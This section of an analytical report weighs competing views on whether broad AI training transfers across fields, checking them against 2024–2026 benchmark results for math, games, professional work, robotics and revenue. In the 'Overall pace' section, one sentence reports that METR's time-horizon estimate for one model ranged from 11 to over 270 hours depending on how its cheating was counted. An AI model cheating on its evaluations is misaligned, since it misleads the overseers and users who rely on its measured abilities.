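Most of the controlled experiments used small models, so this section compares the three views with the record of the largest commercial models. If Amodei and Mechanize's founders are right, training across more fields should have improved models even in fields their developers never trained them on. Patel's argument implies high scores wherever developers bought training data, but little progress in learning a job from experience. Greenblatt expected steady improvement, with no leap when training environments got better. The first two predictions are inferences from general arguments, not forecasts about particular tests.

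### Overall pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Wiblin cited, combines about 40 benchmarks. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

The rate of progress has barely changed in that time. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5, the record rose from 136.6 to 150, or 14.8 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is a rise of 14.9 points a year since GPT-5. A small recent change would be hard to see, though, because the 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, is 6.4 points wide, equivalent to more than five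 months of progress.

This steadiness counts against the idea that better environments would cause a leap, because laboratories were buying far more of them during these two years. Otherwise it fits all three views. Patel can attribute it to developers' spending on expert data for the abilities that benchmarks test, and Amodei can attribute it to compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so the index has gained about 7 points for each doubling of Anthropic's spending, which is consistent with log-linear returns. But a lot of this money pays for serving customers, so the 7 points don't measure the gain from doubling training compute.

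The larger change came in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that progress on the index sped up by 90% that April, which it says roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. But the first reasoning model came out five months later, and models without reasoning also improved faster than before. Their best score rose by about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 11 points a year from then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. These rates depend on a few noisy scores, but they suggest that RL on reasoning wasn't the only cause. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

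We can't tell from METR's time horizons whether progress has sped up again, because its estimates for one model ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how it counted cheating. METR also studied AI research inside Anthropic and, according to a summary by Globaia, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months and considered the risk of faster acceleration significant. Outsiders largely can't verify these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

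### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, which the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unfamiliar. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

A model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the game and controls what it remembers between turns. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The table includes both, and a third from the software project Strands Agents.

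| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | 99.95% (Strands Agents) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different harnesses. The harness greatly affects scores. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best score in the standard harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company had already found in July that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its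 scores without changing the model.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is therefore the fair comparison over time, but it may still exaggerate how much models improved at understanding new games. If the 99.95% that Strands Agents reports for its own software is right, Opus 5 could already work out the games in July with better support. Some of Astra's later advantage in the standard harness would then come from keeping better notes.

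Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that Astra trained on similar games. The scored games are not public, so it probably hadn't memorised their solutions. But anyone can play the public ones, and a developer could write hundreds more in the same style. Such games are well suited to RL because their rules are fixed and a program can check whether a player has won. If OpenAI trained Astra on them, the result shows transfer within one kind of game, like the improvement on harder WebShop tasks after training on easier ones. Otherwise, it is much stronger evidence for general ability.

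In either case, Astra learned each game's rules quickly. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even successful models would need far more trial and error than people. This is evidence against a broad claim that models can't learn from experience, at least within a single game with fixed rules. But Patel's claim is about lessons that have to last for months, and ARC Prize says its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

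Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game of exploration, eight times for practice and then twice for a score. A model has to carry lessons from one long attempt to the next, which is closer to Patel's line of saxophone students. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded in July that AI struggles to learn from experience in this way. The result predates Astra's release, but it supports Patel's view more clearly than ARC-AGI-3 counts against it, because EBR-bench tests the kind of learning he says is missing.

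### Professional work across many occupations

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy. The data company Mercor has extended it with held-out tasks and tested the same models on both versions.

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
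| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Fable 5 had the lowest score on the original test and the highest on Mercor's extension. Mercor's tasks may be harder, but that wouldn't easily explain the change in ranking. Some of the other models had probably trained on material closer to the public tasks. Mercor sells new training data and benefits if public tests look outdated, so another group should repeat the comparison. Even the lower scores show considerable breadth, though we can't tell whether it comes from transfer or from training in most of those occupations.

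Models do much worse when their finished work has to be good enough for a client to accept. The Remote Labor Index gives them freelance projects in architecture, graphic design, video, data analysis and other fields, and people compare the results with a paid professional's. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). About eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

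Better models account for only part of this rise. The Decoder describes a new setup in which the agent can use more than 30 professional programs for up to 24 hours, while a second agent criticises its work like a demanding client. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 better isolates the effect of the model, because the center tested both with the stronger setup. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of projects, about half as many as Fable 5. Models have evidently improved at work that a program can't easily grade. Amodei would expect this if skills carry over from checkable work, but a developer could also achieve it by paying designers to grade designs.

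Models still have a lot of room to improve on two newer tests. *Agents' Last Exam*, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. According to The College Fix, every model, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest of them. SemiAnalysis, which forecast training in hundreds of domains, released its own test, GDPx, in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields that SemiAnalysis considers especially valuable for frontier models, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Both would have scored higher without safety systems that refuse some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

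The most direct comparison with an employee is Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Patel would expect this gap between test scores and useful work in a particular office. The result also fits Greenblatt's view, but it counts against any claim that broad training has already produced a general office worker.

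### Robots as a possible case of transfer

The best recent evidence for the optimists may come from robotics, the field Patel used as his clearest example of poor learning. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model improved even at robotics tasks it had never explicitly trained on. Its demonstrations with real robots included solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap.

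The statement covers only particular tasks, so the model may have practised others with similar robots. If Anthropic used no robotics data, this would be remarkable transfer. However, a 37-point gain between two closely related models looks more like the effect of a specific addition to the training than of a gradual increase in breadth. Better vision or spatial reasoning could also have produced it. Anthropic could clear up much of the uncertainty by saying whether its training environments included any simulated robots.

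### Strong fields and cheap verification

If RL has driven most of the progress, models should be strongest where a program can check the work. A rough comparison supports this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. In this comparison, models are weaker on work that is harder for a program to check, such as the professional tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* and the multi-week office projects described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The robotics, coding and business workflow figures come from Hindustan Times. The table's last column is a rough judgement about the field, not a description of how each test is scored.

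| Field | Best model and score | Can a program check the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | GPT-6 Astra, 98% | Usually |
| Operating a computer | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% | Usually |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9% | Mostly, although tests have gaps |
| Controlling a simulated robot | Claude Fable 5.2, 64.9% | Usually |
| Business workflows | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | Often |
| Freelance projects | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | Rarely |
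| Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% | Partly |
| Multi-week office projects | Claude Fable 5, 3% | Rarely |

The pattern is suggestive, but the tests also differ in how much a model has to get right. Surge AI counts a tax attempt as a pass only if it earns at least 95% of the rubric. For the office projects, which contain thousands of emails, messages and data files, the 3% is the share of tasks on which the model met every criterion. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰). A model can therefore do most of such a project well and still score close to zero. Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low scores, though, since no model met even half the criteria on 31 of the 91 office tasks.

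Comparisons within a single test are safer, but they support the pattern less. In January 2026, *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested models on 160 tasks from each of three fields. The best scores were 27.3% in investment banking, 22.7% in consulting and 25.9% in law. Banking was barely ahead of law, even though bankers' spreadsheets are easier to check than legal advice. GDPx includes a lot of technical work whose results a program can test, and the best model still fails most of the tasks.

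Some of the differences seem to depend on developers' choices. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Programs can check both kinds of work, so ease of checking doesn't explain why the two companies' models lead in different fields, but training priorities may. Similarly, the data company Toloka found that Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 16 points on quick-service restaurant tasks and 13 on logistics, but had no advantage on human resources tasks at a bank.

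These gaps are small compared with overall progress. At 14 points a year, Astra's 3-point deficit in software is about two and a half months of progress. The strongest models tend to be good at most things these tests measure, whereas if RL improved only the fields a developer trained on, a model that leads in one field might be years behind in another its developer had neglected. This pattern suggests that much of the models' improvement is shared across fields, though it could come from pre-training, or from several laboratories covering the same list of fields.

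### Revenue and profits

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown sharply since Patel's essay of December 2025. This growth shows, as Patel had predicted, that models can be worth a lot of money without learning on the job as people do.

Customers' profits have changed less. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of respondents reported some effect on earnings, no more than in its previous survey. That share can stay flat while the effects grow at firms that already benefited, and firms can spend much more on AI while they are still trying it out. The lack of growth is compatible with both Patel's explanation and Amodei's.

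Coding agents led the revenue growth, which fits the commercial strategy of covering the most valuable fields first. Developers also continue to adapt their models to one kind of work after another. OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers and trained the general model to follow professionals' templates for slides, spreadsheets and documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Broad training evidently hasn't yet made this adaptation unnecessary. It may have made each new field cheaper to cover, but we can't tell from revenue figures.

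### What else could explain the progress

Developers improve several parts of a model at once and rarely say what each contributed. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pre-training, RL and alignment. One outside test suggests that more than its written reasoning improved. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what Astra can do without writing out any steps (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. RL can also improve answers given without written reasoning, but such a large gain makes better pre-training or a change in the model's design more likely.

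The undisclosed training data are a bigger problem for measuring transfer. A higher score in tax, like the medical scores that Millidge discussed, may only mean that the developer bought data for that field. The tests also influence those purchases, because a low score, such as 10.8% in tax, shows a developer which kind of data to buy next. Mercor, Surge AI and Toloka all publish such scores and sell data to developers, and SemiAnalysis made GDPx with 14 specialised data suppliers.

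Most of these problems make success hard to interpret, because extra training in a field, a better pre-trained model and more computing time can all raise a score without any transfer. They explain failure less well, so the poor results on EBR-bench and on Epoch's own work tasks deserve more weight than their small scale might suggest. Failures can also mislead, as the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. Epoch could test its conclusion about learning from experience by giving models better ways to retain what they learn from one game to the next.
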